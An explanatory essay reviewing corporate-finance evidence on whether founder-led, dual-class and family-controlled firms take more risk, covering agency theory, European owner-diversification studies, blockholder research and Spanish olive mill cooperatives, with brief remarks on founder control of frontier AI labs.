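# Do founder-led and controlled companies take more risk? The corporate-finance evidence and what it says about frontier AI labs

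## Who controls a company, and how researchers measure its risk

Corporate control is the power to decide who sits on a company's board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Many large companies are widely held, meaning that thousands of investors own small stakes, no single owner has control, and salaried managers run the business. In a controlled company, a founder, a family or another company has enough votes to choose the board alone. Economists have spent decades studying whether controlled companies take more risk, innovate more and break more rules than widely held ones.

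In 1776, Adam Smith doubted that directors in charge of other people's money would watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) begins from that passage and builds the framework that much of the later research uses. The same questions now arise for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because founders control several of them.

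### Four labels that overlap

A founder-CEO is a chief executive who founded the company, and a professional CEO is one who did not. Either may hold many votes or few. A controlling shareholder, or controller, is a person, family or entity with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, whether or not they have ever worked at the company. A dual-class firm has two or more kinds of stock with different numbers of votes per share, usually to keep insiders in control.

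The term "family firm" is looser. It covers companies in which the founder or the founder's relatives hold a large stake or run the business, and the threshold varies by study. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) counted a company as run by its founding family if a family member was one of the two most senior officers, however little stock the family owned. About 24% of the 371 large US industrial companies in their 1980 sample met that test.

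These labels often apply to the same company, but not always. A founder who still runs the business but has sold all but 3% of the ordinary shares is the founder-CEO of a widely held firm. If a founder retires and keeps a block of high-vote stock, the company has a controller and a professional CEO. Grandchildren who own 60% of the shares and hire an outsider as manager have a family firm by any ownership threshold, though not by the test of Morck and colleagues. A subsidiary's controller is its parent company, not a founder or family. Results about founder-CEOs therefore do not necessarily apply to controllers, and two studies of "family firms" may have sampled rather different companies.

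### Votes and money

Stock gives its owner votes and cash-flow rights, meaning a share of the company's profits and value. With one vote per share, an owner has the same percentage of both. With dual-class shares, the percentages can differ because some shares carry more votes than others.

In a company with 100 million shares, the founder might hold 10 million with ten votes each, while the public holds the other 90 million with one vote each. The founder then has 10% of the cash-flow rights but 52.6% of the votes (100 million of 190 million). The gap between the two percentages, here 42.6 points, is called the wedge. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, for a voting majority.

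SpaceX plans to use the same ratio. CNA reported in May 2026 that the filing for its public share sale gives Class B shares ten votes and Class A shares one, and that Elon Musk will hold most of the Class B stock. Wedges on this scale existed by 1985. Morck and colleagues cite a study from that year by Harry and Linda DeAngelo of 45 large dual-class corporations, in which top managers held a median of 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the cash flows from common stock.

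The wedge matters because public shareholders bear most of the loss from a founder's mistake and cannot vote the founder out. If the founder in the example approves a project that loses $100 million, the founder loses $10 million and the public shareholders lose the rest.

### Four predictions about a controller's behaviour

Theory does not settle whether a controller will take more or less risk than a hired manager, because researchers use four lines of reasoning that lead to different predictions.

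One theory is that owning stock aligns a manager's interests with the value of the firm. Jensen and Meckling start with an owner-manager who holds all the stock. Spending a dollar of company money on a grander office costs that owner a full dollar. After the owner sells 5% of the stock, it costs only 95 cents, so the spending goes up a little. Jensen and Meckling suspected that a bigger problem was lost effort. As the stake shrinks, the manager has less reason to do the hard work of finding profitable new ventures, and may avoid them simply because new technology takes trouble to learn. By this reasoning, a controller with a large stake should take on uncertain but worthwhile projects that a hired manager would pass up.

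Two features of their model matter for dual-class firms. First, the outside shares carry no votes, so nobody can remove the owner, and the owner's cash-flow stake is the only source of discipline. Second, buyers of those shares foresee how the owner will behave and pay only what the firm will be worth under an owner with weaker incentives, so the seller bears the expected loss. Investors who buy low-vote stock at a fair price have therefore not necessarily lost anything. This conclusion depends on buyers guessing correctly, and it does not extend to people who are not party to the sale.

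Morck and colleagues contrast alignment with entrenchment, the ability of a manager or owner to stay in charge despite poor results. A manager with few shares has to worry about hostile bidders, competitors and rivals for the job, but one with many votes can ignore most of these threats. They cite a 1979 report that no company whose insiders owned more than 30% had ever fallen to a hostile takeover. A founder's standing, long tenure or personality can also protect a manager who owns very little. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* reproduces a later passage, from 1997, in which Shleifer and Vishny make the more general point that a large investor's interests need not match those of other investors, employees or managers.

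Entrenched controllers can follow their own preferences, which may lead them to take more risk, by investing heavily in a favourite technology, or less, by choosing a quiet life. *Corporate Governance and Risk‐Taking* (John, Litov and Yeung, 2008) describes how insiders who draw private benefits from a company avoid risks that would have paid off for shareholders, because they want to protect those benefits. Stronger legal protection for investors limits the benefits and so reduces the excess caution. The paper also acknowledges arguments for the opposite relationship.

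The third argument concerns wealth. Suppose a project has equal odds of raising a company's value by 60% or cutting it by 40%. On average it adds 10%, and an investor with 1% of their savings in the company should welcome it, since the worst outcome costs them 0.4% of those savings. A controller whose entire fortune is in the company could lose 40% of everything. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, because one win and one loss leave 96% of the starting fortune (1.6 × 0.6). Such a controller has good reason to refuse projects that diversified shareholders would like. Hired managers have a similar problem because their careers depend on one company. Jensen and Meckling observe that managers whose skills fit only one firm, or who would struggle to find another job, have reason to avoid bankruptcy even when shareholders would gain from the gamble. So both controllers and hired managers are often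 cautious, and which of them takes more risk depends on who has more to lose.

Limited liability, by contrast, encourages risk-taking, because shareholders can lose only what they put in and lenders bear any loss beyond that. Jensen and Meckling argue that nobody lends $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000 because the entrepreneur would be like someone playing poker with borrowed money who could lose only a tiny stake.

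For example, a company might owe its lenders $100 million and have a choice between two projects. Project A returns $115 million for certain, which leaves the owner $15 million after the debt. Project B returns either $220 million or nothing, with equal odds. Project B is worth less on average ($110 million), but the owner's average share is $60 million, because the owner keeps $120 million if it succeeds and loses nothing more if it fails. The lenders' average falls from $100 million to $50 million. Lenders anticipate this, so they charge more or write restrictions into the loan. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such terms could fully protect lenders, because the restrictions would have to cover most of the firm's operating decisions. People who suffer external harm, meaning damage borne by those who are neither owners nor lenders, have no loan contract in which to set restrictions.

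All four predictions can apply to the same person. The founder with 10% of the shares and 52.6% of the votes bears ten cents of each wasted dollar, so alignment is weak. The other shareholders cannot vote the founder out, so entrenchment is strong. The founder's caution depends on whether the 10% stake is nearly all their wealth, and boldness from limited liability depends on how much the company has borrowed. Share registers seldom show a controller's other assets, so the predictions are hard to tell apart in practice.

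### What researchers count as risk

In these studies, corporate risk-taking usually means the volatility of a firm's profits or share price, or its spending on uncertain projects. Volatility is normally a standard deviation, which measures how far yearly figures stray from their average. Two companies may both earn an average of 5% on their assets over five years, but one that earns 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, while one that earns 15, −5, 20, −10 and 5% has a standard deviation of about 12.7.

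| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of operating returns | How much profit, relative to assets, varies from year to year | Rare disasters that did not happen in the years studied; swings that managers smooth out in the accounts |
| Volatility of share returns | How much the share price moves, often after subtracting movements of the whole market | Companies without listed shares; the difference between a risky business and a busy market in its stock |
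| Research and development (R&D) | Money spent on projects with uncertain results | Whether the research is daring or routine; research that the accounts do not list separately |
| Capital spending | Money spent on plant and equipment | Whether the expansion is into a familiar business or a new one |
| Debt | How far borrowing magnifies the owners' gains and losses | The safety of the underlying business |
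| Survival | Whether the company still exists some years later | Gambles that succeeded; the reason a company disappeared |

The gap in the first row is serious. A company with a 1% chance of ruin each year has about a 95% chance of surviving a five-year window, and its profits may look stable throughout.

Share-price volatility can make controlled firms look less risky than they are. *Corporate Governance, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Information Flow* links openness to takeovers with more informative share prices, because the possibility of a bid gives investors a reason to gather private information and trade on it. Firm-specific price movement therefore partly reflects traders' research. A company that nobody can take over may have a steadier share price simply because fewer people study it, even if it runs its business no differently from other firms.

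Debt is also an ambiguous measure of risk-taking. Jensen and Meckling expected regulated utilities and banks to carry more debt than other firms at the same level of risk, so a fairly safe business can borrow heavily. A controller may also borrow to avoid issuing new voting shares, more to keep power than out of a taste for risk. Spending and borrowing decisions also leave much of the variation in a company's results unexplained. In *The impact of subordinate executives' confidence and ability on corporate risk-taking*, a working paper, investment and financing activities account for roughly 36% of the volatility of return on assets and 24% of the volatility of cash flow.

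Studying only companies that are still listed can make firms that are hard to buy look better than they are. A successful widely held company may leave the stock exchange because a rival acquired it, while a dual-class company with worse results stays listed because its controller refused to sell.

None of the six measures reflects harm to outsiders until it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer, so a company could impose large risks on outsiders and still appear conservative on every row of the table.

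### Why a simple comparison misleads

If founder-led companies have more volatile profits than others, the founders may be the cause. Or founders may tend to run young companies in unsettled industries, where profits would be volatile whoever was in charge. Economists call this the selection problem. Companies that end up with a founder or a controller differ from the rest for reasons other than control itself.

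In *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009) found that good performance made founders less likely to remain CEO. This runs against the natural guess that founders stay at successful companies and lose their jobs at failing ones, which would make the remaining founder-CEOs look better than founders in general. They also found that founders were more likely to step down after either unusually low or unusually high operating performance. If so, a raw comparison may understate how extreme the results of founder-led companies are, because some founders leave just after the extremes.

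To separate a founder's effect on performance from the effect of performance on whether the founder stays in charge, the study used the number of people who founded each company and the proportion of them who had died. Both change the odds that a founder is in charge, and neither should depend on last year's profits. But companies with dead founders tend to be old, and age itself affects performance, so the method works only if the analysis accounts for age properly.

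Share ownership raises a similar difficulty. In the 1980 data of Morck and colleagues, Tobin's Q (a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets) was about 0.3 higher at companies whose boards owned 5% of the stock than at those whose boards owned almost none. Q fell as board ownership rose from 5% to 25%, then rose slowly beyond that. Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues still treat a rise followed by a fall as a well-known result. But the average Q was only 0.85, and Morck and colleagues thought the initial increase was too large for incentives alone to explain. Successful firms give more stock bonuses, and their managers exercise more stock options, so success may have caused some of the ownership. The study also measures value, and a company can be worth more without taking more risk.

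Founders and their early backers choose the share structure too. In *Sticking around Too Long*, Kim and Michaely (2019) studied 920 US dual-class firms from 1971 to 2015 and note that the structure is especially common among young companies with high growth opportunities. To compare it with one share, one vote, they followed the same firms over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between companies. They also paired each dual-class firm with a single-class firm in the same industry and year that had a similar valuation and size at its IPO, and corrected for single-class firms leaving the stock market more often.

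Researchers can pair companies only on traits recorded in the database, and a founder's appetite for risk isn't one of them. A bold founder might insist on shares with ten votes each and also risk the company on an unproven technology. Extra votes and risk-taking would then be correlated in the data, but taking away the extra votes might not make the founder more careful.

This is why researchers value natural experiments, outside events that alter control for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects, such as a chief executive's sudden death or a change in the law on voting stock. Researchers compare how the affected companies changed after the event with how similar, unaffected companies changed over the same period, and attribute the difference to the change in control. Morck and colleagues considered studying such events but decided against it because, they wrote, large, unexpected changes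 in ownership were fairly rare except in contests for control, when much else happens at once.

Such events also have drawbacks as evidence. A sudden death removes the founder's skill and contacts as well as their authority, and the votes may pass to heirs who behave differently. A change in the law affects only the companies that the old rule constrained, and these may be small, old or in one country.

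## European firms whose owners hold all their wealth in one company

The argument from wealth depends on what else a controller owns, and researchers long had to guess at that. Some assumed that a shareholder with a large block had most of their money in it, while others assumed that such people were rich enough to have diversified. *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura, 2011) reconstructed the portfolios of the largest shareholders in 46,691 European companies, almost 95% of them private, and compared the risks that the companies took.

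### Why the rest of the portfolio matters

Suppose again that a project will either raise a company's value by 60% or cut it by 40%, at even odds. Economists often describe a cautious person with logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally at any level of wealth. Going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much to this person as going from $10 million to $20 million, and halving their wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. They accept a gamble only if it raises the average logarithm of their wealth.

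Two owners with the same attitude to risk consider the same project, which has two equally likely outcomes. The first has all their wealth in the company and would end up with either 1.6 or 0.6 times their starting wealth. The average change in the logarithm of wealth is ½(0.470 − 0.511) = −0.020, so this owner refuses. The second has a tenth of their wealth in the company and would end up with either 1.06 or 0.96 times their starting wealth. The average change is ½(0.058 − 0.041) = +0.009, so this owner accepts.

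With these odds, the owner is indifferent when five-sixths of their wealth is in the company, and refuses the project above that share. A more cautious owner would refuse at a lower share. An owner with all their wealth in the company would still accept a project of this kind that put only a tenth of the company's value at stake, so under-diversification mainly discourages projects that are large relative to the firm. The example assumes that the owner's other assets are safe. Shares in three rival companies would protect the owner much less, because one slump could hit all of them. An AI founder's choice would also depend on how much of their fortune lay outside the company.

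### Tracing owners through chains of companies

Faccio and colleagues used the "top 250,000" file of Amadeus, a database with accounts and shareholder lists for private and listed European companies. In the larger countries, the file includes companies with revenue of at least €15 million, assets of at least €30 million or at least 200 employees. The researchers excluded companies with a government shareholder, and also financial firms, because regulation heavily influences the risks those firms take. The UK, France and Spain supplied about two-thirds of the observations.

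Where one company owned shares in another, the researchers traced the chain of owners to its end. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a manufacturer. Under this method, she has 40% of the manufacturer's votes, the smallest stake in the chain, and 24% of its cash-flow rights (60% of 40%). The largest shareholder in the sample had on average 64% of the votes and 62% of the cash-flow rights, so these owners firmly controlled their companies and the gap between their votes and cash-flow rights was typically small.

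The researchers then searched the database for the same shareholder's other stakes, and measured diversification in three ways:

- The number of companies in which the owner held shares. This is simple, but it overstates diversification for someone with a fortune in one company and token stakes in ten others.
- One minus the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squared share of the portfolio in each company. An owner of one company scores 0, and an owner with equal stakes in four scores 0.75.
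- The correlation between share returns in the company's industry and returns on the owner's whole portfolio, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means more diversification.

The median owner held shares in one company and the average owner in four. The average score on the Herfindahl measure of diversification was 0.174, about what an owner would get with 91% of a portfolio in one company and 3% in each of three others. But 0.34% of owners had stakes in more than 100 companies, and one, presumably an institution, had stakes in 972. Owners with larger stakes tended to hold shares in fewer companies, though the correlation was only −0.31, so the size of an owner's stake is a poor guide to how much of their wealth is in that company.

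To measure risk, the researchers took each company's operating profit as a percentage of its assets, subtracted the average for its industry and country that year, and calculated the standard deviation over at least five years between 1999 and 2007. The standard deviation averaged 5.41 percentage points.

### Size of the effect

Companies whose owners had more diversified portfolios had more volatile profits, after controlling for debt, profitability, sales growth, size, age, the owner's cash-flow rights, industry and country. Volatility was 0.192 points higher for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the number of companies the owner held. An owner at the third quartile held nine times as many companies as one at the first, which corresponds to about 0.42 points more volatility, or 7.8% of the average. The other two measures gave similar results.

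| Measure of the owner's diversification | Extra volatility, comparing different owners | Extra volatility, following the same owners over time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies held | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| One minus the Herfindahl index | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Low correlation with the company's industry | 10.1% | 3.0% |

*Each figure is the rise from the first to the third quartile of diversification, as a percentage of average volatility.*

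A 2010 draft of *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura) gave an average estimate of 7.04%, compared with 7.52% in the published article, even though the draft adjusted profits for country but not for industry. The effect is fairly stable but not large. Company size mattered more than twice as much, and volatility was 18% lower at the third quartile of size than at the first. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the differences in volatility between companies.

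Among owners with similar portfolios, those entitled to more of the company's profits ran slightly riskier firms. Volatility was higher at the third quartile of cash-flow rights than at the first, by 3.7% of average volatility. This is what alignment predicts. If a large stake were the same as an undiversified fortune, one would expect owners with larger stakes to run safer firms.

A family with one factory and an investor with stakes in 30 companies may each hold 60% of the votes, but the study gives reason to expect the family to be more cautious. Controlled firms therefore don't take less risk as a general rule. Nearly all the comparisons are between controlled companies, so they don't show whether either kind of controller takes more risk than the hired managers of a widely held firm.

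### Do owners change the risk, or choose it?

Diversified investors may simply buy riskier companies. The right-hand column of the table partly addresses this by comparing each owner with themselves as their portfolio grows or shrinks, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as a bold temperament. These estimates are smaller, and two of the three are only weakly significant (p-values of about 0.07 and 0.08). The comparison still cannot rule out selection, because an owner who buys several risky companies will have both more companies and a riskier average company.

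To test whether owners influence their companies or only select them, Faccio and colleagues looked at what happened to an owner's existing companies after an acquisition worth at least 10% of the owner's equity wealth. Among the 2,185 acquirers with enough data, the average number of companies held rose from 14.5 to 21.9, and volatility in the existing companies rose from 5.00 to 5.51 points (p < 0.001). If owners only selected companies, the existing ones should not have changed. But the main estimate implies a rise of only about 0.08 points from a portfolio expansion of this size, compared with the 0.51 observed. Owners may also make acquisitions when they are already expanding all their companies, and the test had no comparison group.

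Inheritance reduces that problem because an heir does not choose which company to receive. The researchers looked for companies where someone with the same surname replaced the largest shareholder on the register, then used news searches to exclude sales of the stake. This left 84 successions with enough data. Heirs held fewer companies than their predecessors (3.8 against 4.1 on average), and profit volatility fell from 4.09 to 3.50 points. In 84 similar companies without a succession, it rose from 4.02 to 4.38. The difference between the two changes is 0.94 points (p = 0.05).

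The fall in volatility is in the predicted direction, but the portfolio effect probably doesn't explain most of it. Applying the main estimate to a drop from 4.1 to 3.8 companies gives a reduction of about 0.02 points. Other changes that come with a new generation, such as inexperience or a wish to keep the family firm safe, probably did more. Owners can also plan a handover for a quiet period, and Faccio and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved traits might explain both the timing and the change in volatility.

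Their remaining test used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect a company's risk only through its owner's portfolio. They chose the average diversification of the owners of other companies in the same country and industry. The estimated effect was five to nine times as large as in the main comparison. At the upper end, a firm whose owner held nine times as many companies would be about 70% more volatile than average, which is hard to believe. The estimate is probably too large because owners in volatile industries diversify in response to the volatility, so the instrument is related to risk in its own right. The researchers saw a similar problem with competition, and repeated the test for companies outside the UK using the diversification of UK owners in the same industry. This gave even larger estimates.

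All the tests show an effect in the same direction. The size estimates of 3% to 10% are more plausible than those from acquisitions, successions or instrumental variables.

Amadeus also covers only shares in European companies above a certain size, not property, bonds or shares in firms incorporated elsewhere, so someone with one factory and a large property portfolio looks undiversified. Faccio and colleagues had to value stakes at book value. They also had to treat every relative as a separate investor, so a family whose members each own a different company looks like several people with one company each. The size of the largest stake recorded in Amadeus had a correlation of only 0.67 with official sources for the UK, against 0.89 for Spain, but leaving out UK companies barely changed the result.

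The survival test is harder to interpret. Companies with diversified owners were less likely to survive for five years, which is consistent with greater risk-taking. But only 45% of all companies in the test survived, which is low for businesses of this size. Some of the rest may have merged or dropped out of the database rather than failed, and investors who own many companies are more likely to merge or restructure them.

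### Listed companies, and how much firms invest

The effect on volatility almost disappears among listed companies. Faccio and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.212 for private companies and one 0.191 smaller for listed companies, which leaves 0.021. They attribute the difference to large shareholders having more say in private firms, where families more often hold the top management posts.

*Owners' portfolio diversification and firm investment* (Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues, 2015), a conference presentation by a team including two of the same researchers, gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In a random 5% of its European sample, the controlling shareholder sat on the board in 51.2% of listed companies and 50.8% of private ones.

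Their main subject was how much companies invest, as well as how risky the investments are. In their model, a company spends K² on a project and gets back αK, where α is uncertain, with average μ and standard deviation σ. Riskier projects have a higher average return, though the extra return shrinks as risk rises. The controller owns a fraction λ of the company and has put x into other investments, whose returns have standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the company's. The controller maximises expected wealth minus a/2 times its variance, where a is the degree of risk aversion. The variance is:

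(λKσ)² + (xs)² + 2λKσxsρ

The middle term is the risk of the other investments on their own, and no decision about the company can change it. The owner's portfolio therefore affects the company only through the last term, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For a given σ, the best choice is K = (μ − aσxsρ) / (2 + aλσ²). If the portfolio becomes safer or less correlated with the company, the owner invests more and chooses riskier projects.

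If a company cannot raise all the money it wants, a better-diversified owner still prefers riskier projects, but outside funders supply less money for them, so total investment falls. Owner diversification should therefore make investment riskier whether or not a company has easy access to finance, but increase the amount invested only if it does.

Lyandres and colleagues tested the prediction about how much companies invest, using data on 162,688 companies in 34 European countries from 1999 to 2010 and treating listed companies as the ones with easy access to capital. They estimate that listed companies whose owners have nine times as many holdings invest about 0.8% of assets more a year, compared with an average of 10.9%. For private companies, the same difference in holdings is associated with a decrease of less than 0.1% of assets, compared with an average of 6.9%. After large acquisitions,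 investment in the owner's existing companies rose from 10.6% to 14.8% of assets in 97 listed firms and fell from 7.7% to 7.1% in 2,357 private ones. Both changes have p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

Two further checks weaken the case. When the researchers sorted companies by a score of financial strength instead of by whether they were listed, the positive effect shrank to about a fifth of its size. They also used the owner's distance from the national stock market as an instrument, assuming that people who live further away diversify less. This produced an effect in listed companies almost 400 times as large as the ordinary estimate, which suggests that distance affects investment in ways other than through diversification. *Owners' Portfolio Diversification and Firm Investment* (Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues, 2019) reports a positive effect of diversification on investment for listed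 companies and one that "tends to be negative" for private companies.

Capital spending is therefore an unreliable measure of a private company's willingness to take risk. According to the model, a private company with a diversified owner may run riskier projects and spend less on them, so it would look riskier judged by volatility and more cautious judged by investment. The near-zero effect on volatility in listed companies counts against the model, which predicts more risk there too.

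### Other large shareholders

A cautious controlling shareholder may face other investors who own large blocks of shares. Mishra (2011), in *Multiple Large Shareholders and Corporate Risk Taking*, studied 1,686 companies in nine East Asian countries, where about half of firms have more than one large shareholder. Companies with a dominant shareholder took less risk, but companies where other large shareholders were present and had more votes took more. The second effect was strongest in family-dominated firms. Mishra interprets the results to mean that dominant owners invest too conservatively to protect their private benefits, and that the other large shareholders resist this.

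The pushback can happen through voting. Suppose one shareholder has 30% of the votes and prefers safe projects, while thousands of small investors hold the other 70% and prefer riskier ones. If the small investors vote only a third of their shares, they cast about 23% of the votes and lose. If another investor buys 12% from them and votes for the riskier projects, the remaining small holders still cast about 19%, and the riskier projects win by 31% to 30%. An investor with 12% has more at stake than the small holders and will usually want a level of risk between what they and the largest shareholder prefer.

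Rossetto, Selmane and Staglianò tested this idea on US companies in the S&P 1500 in *Ownership Concentration and Firm Risk*, a 2022 working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics. They counted anyone with more than 5% of the shares as a blockholder and left out companies with none. Profit volatility averaged about 3 percentage points in companies with one blockholder, and a second blockholder was associated with a further 0.66 points, or 22% more. Volatility rose again with each additional blockholder. The 2023 journal version, which has the same title, reports the same 22%.

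In the working paper, Rossetto and colleagues also tried to reproduce the earlier findings about the largest shareholder. Companies were less risky when the largest block was worth more in dollars, which fits the under-diversification argument, but the results for the block's percentage size were unclear. This is only a partial test of Faccio and colleagues' conclusion, because Rossetto and colleagues did not reconstruct shareholders' portfolios. A $1 billion block may be a founder's entire fortune or a tiny part of a fund manager's holdings, and the largest blockholder in this sample was most often a financial institution.

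Risky companies might attract several medium-sized investors instead of becoming risky because of them. Rossetto and colleagues doubted that any valid instrument for ownership exists, so they checked the timing. Increases in the number of blockholders preceded increases in volatility, but volatility did not predict the later number of blockholders. They also found no relationship between the two in regulated industries such as utilities and transport, where shareholders have less room to change a company's risk. However, any relationship is harder to detect in a smaller group of companies, which weakens that evidence.

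The largest shareholder in the US sample owned 12.7% on average, so a second investor could change the outcome of a vote. In the European sample, the average controller had 64% of the votes, too many for the other shareholders to outvote. They could only argue with the controller or try to sell their shares.

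## Spanish olive mills and the wish to keep control

An owner whose wealth is all in one company has good reason to protect it from failure. Yet most families who owned olive oil mills in the province of Jaén, in southern Spain, chose not to join a cooperative. Joining would have lowered their business risk but ended their control of the mill. Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, followed every mill in the province from 1944 to 1998, and an independent mill could join a cooperative in any of those years.

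The researchers collected the data by hand from government registers that mills had to update each year. They counted 1,237 mills as family-owned at some point, meaning one family held undivided rights to the assets. The registers also listed 229 corporations, owned by unrelated investors and run by professional managers, and 320 cooperatives.

### What a mill gained and lost by joining

Cooperatives guaranteed their members a price per ton of olives, marketed the oil, gave technical advice and arranged loans through rural credit unions. Under the most recent law in the period, cooperatives paid no tax for ten years and half the normal rate after that. Joining was free, and members typically paid about six euros per ton towards running costs. Spanish law required cooperatives to accept almost any applicant in the same line of business, so the decision to join was the mill owner's. Gomez-Mejia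 and colleagues argue that owners knew the terms well because most lived in small farming towns where the terms were common knowledge.

In return, the family gave up its business and could not leave the cooperative. The mill dropped the family name, delivered all its olives to the cooperative and could not compete with it. Nearly all joiners also sold the cooperative their plant and equipment. A professional chief executive ran the cooperative and answered to a board. Each member had one vote, whatever its size, in an assembly of about 100, so a family that had made every decision in its own mill now had roughly 1% of the votes.

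### Which families joined

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues compared joining rates with a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic multiplies the rate of an event without assuming how the underlying rate changes over time. A coefficient of b multiplies the rate by e^b, so a coefficient of −1 means a rate about 37% of the comparison group's. Their controls included the mill's size, age and technology, the national harvest, rainfall and the number of mills in the district that had recently joined.

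They expected families to become more willing to join as their ties to the business weakened, and the estimates follow that order.

| Who owned and ran the mill | Mills in this position at some point | Coefficient (standard error) | Joining rate compared with non-family mills | Joining rate compared with founder-run mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding family | 1,086 | −4.86 (0.29) | 0.8% | 1 |
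| Founder's relatives | 241 | −3.68 (0.39) | 2.5% | 3.3 times |
| Relatives as owners, with hired managers | 80 | −3.19 (0.59) | 4.1% | 5.3 times |

*The rates in the last two columns follow from the coefficients. Some mills moved from one group to another, so the numbers of mills add up to more than 1,237.*

The gap between family and non-family mills is too large to take at face value. The paper codes its family variable as one for mills that stayed in family hands and zero for mills that became part of a cooperative. If that definition applies here, the comparison group includes mills that had joined a cooperative, which would exaggerate the difference. In the summary statistics, non-family mills also average 0.10 on the yearly measure of joining. If a tenth of the independent corporations really joined each year, only about one in eight would have stayed out for 20 years.

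Comparing one kind of family mill with another largely avoids this problem, because the non-family group cancels out. Founder-run mills joined at about a fifth of the rate of mills with hired managers. The difference between the two groups run or owned by relatives is less certain. At 0.49, it is smaller than the standard error of the second estimate, although the paper reports all the differences as highly significant.

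Each additional mill in the district that had joined in the previous five years also raised the joining rate by about 55%. Families may have been copying one another, or learning from people they trusted that the cooperative kept its promises.

### What independence cost

Family mills that stayed independent closed at about 1.9 times the rate of those that joined a cooperative (a coefficient of 0.66). For illustration, if a mill in a cooperative had a 5% chance of closing each year, an independent one would have about a 9.7% chance. After ten years, 60% of the cooperative mills would still be open, but only 36% of the independent ones.

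The registers recorded tons of olives sold but not earnings, so the researchers judged performance by tonnage. Independent family mills did slightly worse against their own previous year and sold about 16% less relative to similar mills.

Family mills also had steadier output. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues measured variability by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a mill's sales divided by its average sales. The coefficient averaged 0.05 for family mills and 0.13 for the others, and the gap was 0.02 after controls. Variability rose when a mill's sales moved far from the previous year's level in either direction, but it rose less in family mills. Family mills would therefore appear to take less risk than other mills if risk were measured by volatility, but more if it were measured by survival.

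These comparisons have several weaknesses:

- Family mills were smaller, with an average of 9 workers against 17, and only 2% used modern centrifuges, against 20% of the others. Staying out may have kept them small and old-fashioned, or small and old-fashioned mills may have been the ones that stayed out and failed.
- The researchers controlled for the number of workers but had no data on how much land each mill's owners farmed. Part of the sales gap may simply reflect scale.
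- On average, 85% of a family mill's years in the data fell under Franco, whose rule ended in 1975, compared with 48% for other mills. Mills closed about seven times as fast in that period, other things equal. A single control for the regime may not separate the effect of family ownership from that of a bad few decades.
- A cooperative can shut one member's old press and carry on, so some closures inside cooperatives may not have counted as failures.

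The guaranteed prices and tax relief make the higher closure rate believable, but not its exact size. Steady tonnage is weaker evidence that owners avoided new ventures, because a mill with the same suppliers every year would have steady sales regardless of its owner's attitude to risk.

### Socioemotional wealth

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues attribute the refusals to socioemotional wealth, their term for the non-financial value a family gets from its company. This includes exercising authority, having a sense of identity, being able to give relatives jobs and hoping to pass the business on.

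The argument borrows from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they accept more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Studies of companies usually use a financial target as the reference point, but Gomez-Mejia and colleagues propose that a family uses the control it already has. Joining the cooperative is then a certain loss of control, and staying out is a gamble that might avoid it.

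They also divide risk into two kinds. Performance hazard is the chance that a company fails or falls short of its target. Venturing risk comes from trying new products or methods with uncertain results. They argue that a family accepts a high performance hazard to keep control, which puts the company in danger, so the family avoids ventures that could destroy it.

This changes what the argument from wealth predicts. Faccio and colleagues found that undiversified owners ran companies with steadier profits. The olive mills suggest that such owners may also turn down outside capital, mergers or partnerships that would make the company safer but dilute their control. In Jaén, the families who made that choice owned the whole mill and bore most of the financial cost. A founder whose voting power far exceeds their ownership stake could keep control while bearing much less of it. A lab founder's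 attachment to a mission could influence these decisions much as a family's attachment to its name does.

### Could ordinary benefits of control explain the result?

Prospect theory isn't necessary to explain why a family kept its mill. Suppose a mill earns its family €10,000 a year whether or not it joins the cooperative. Its chance of closing each year is 8% if independent and 4% in the cooperative, so it can expect to last 12.5 or 25 years. Ignoring interest and whatever the family earns after the mill closes, joining is worth €250,000 and independence €125,000. But if the family values running its own mill at another €10,000 a year, independence is also worth €250,000. If it values control more than that, it should refuse to join, even if it weighs gains and losses equally.

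Jensen and Meckling's owner-manager already had non-financial benefits of this kind. These benefits can also explain part of the pattern across generations. An owner who works in the mill would lose a job and the power to hire relatives by giving up control, while an owner who had left the work to hired managers would lose much less.

Joining could also be a poor financial deal. The cooperative paid members by the weight of olives they delivered, so a family that made its living from pressing other people's olives might have lost that income. Joining was permanent, but the offer stayed open, so an unsure owner could wait another year. These reasons would apply to a corporation too, so they don't explain why families would join less often, but they might explain why so few mills joined at all.

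The two accounts differ over what happens when business gets worse. If control has a fixed value to a family, a rising chance of failure should push it towards the cooperative, since it would lose control in a bankruptcy anyway. If the family is gambling to avoid a loss, it may become more reluctant to join. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues report that family mills did become more reluctant as their sales fell below past levels, which favours their theory, but they mention this as an additional analysis and give no figures. In their main estimates, which cover all mills, past sales had no significant effect on joining, and mills that outsold their peers were slightly more likely to join.

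A better test would vary the terms of the offer. If loss aversion matters, families should demand much more to give up control than comparable families would pay to acquire it. Offering a cooperative that let members keep their name would help show whether identity or authority mattered more. Every mill in Jaén faced more or less the same offer, so the data is not enough to settle either question.

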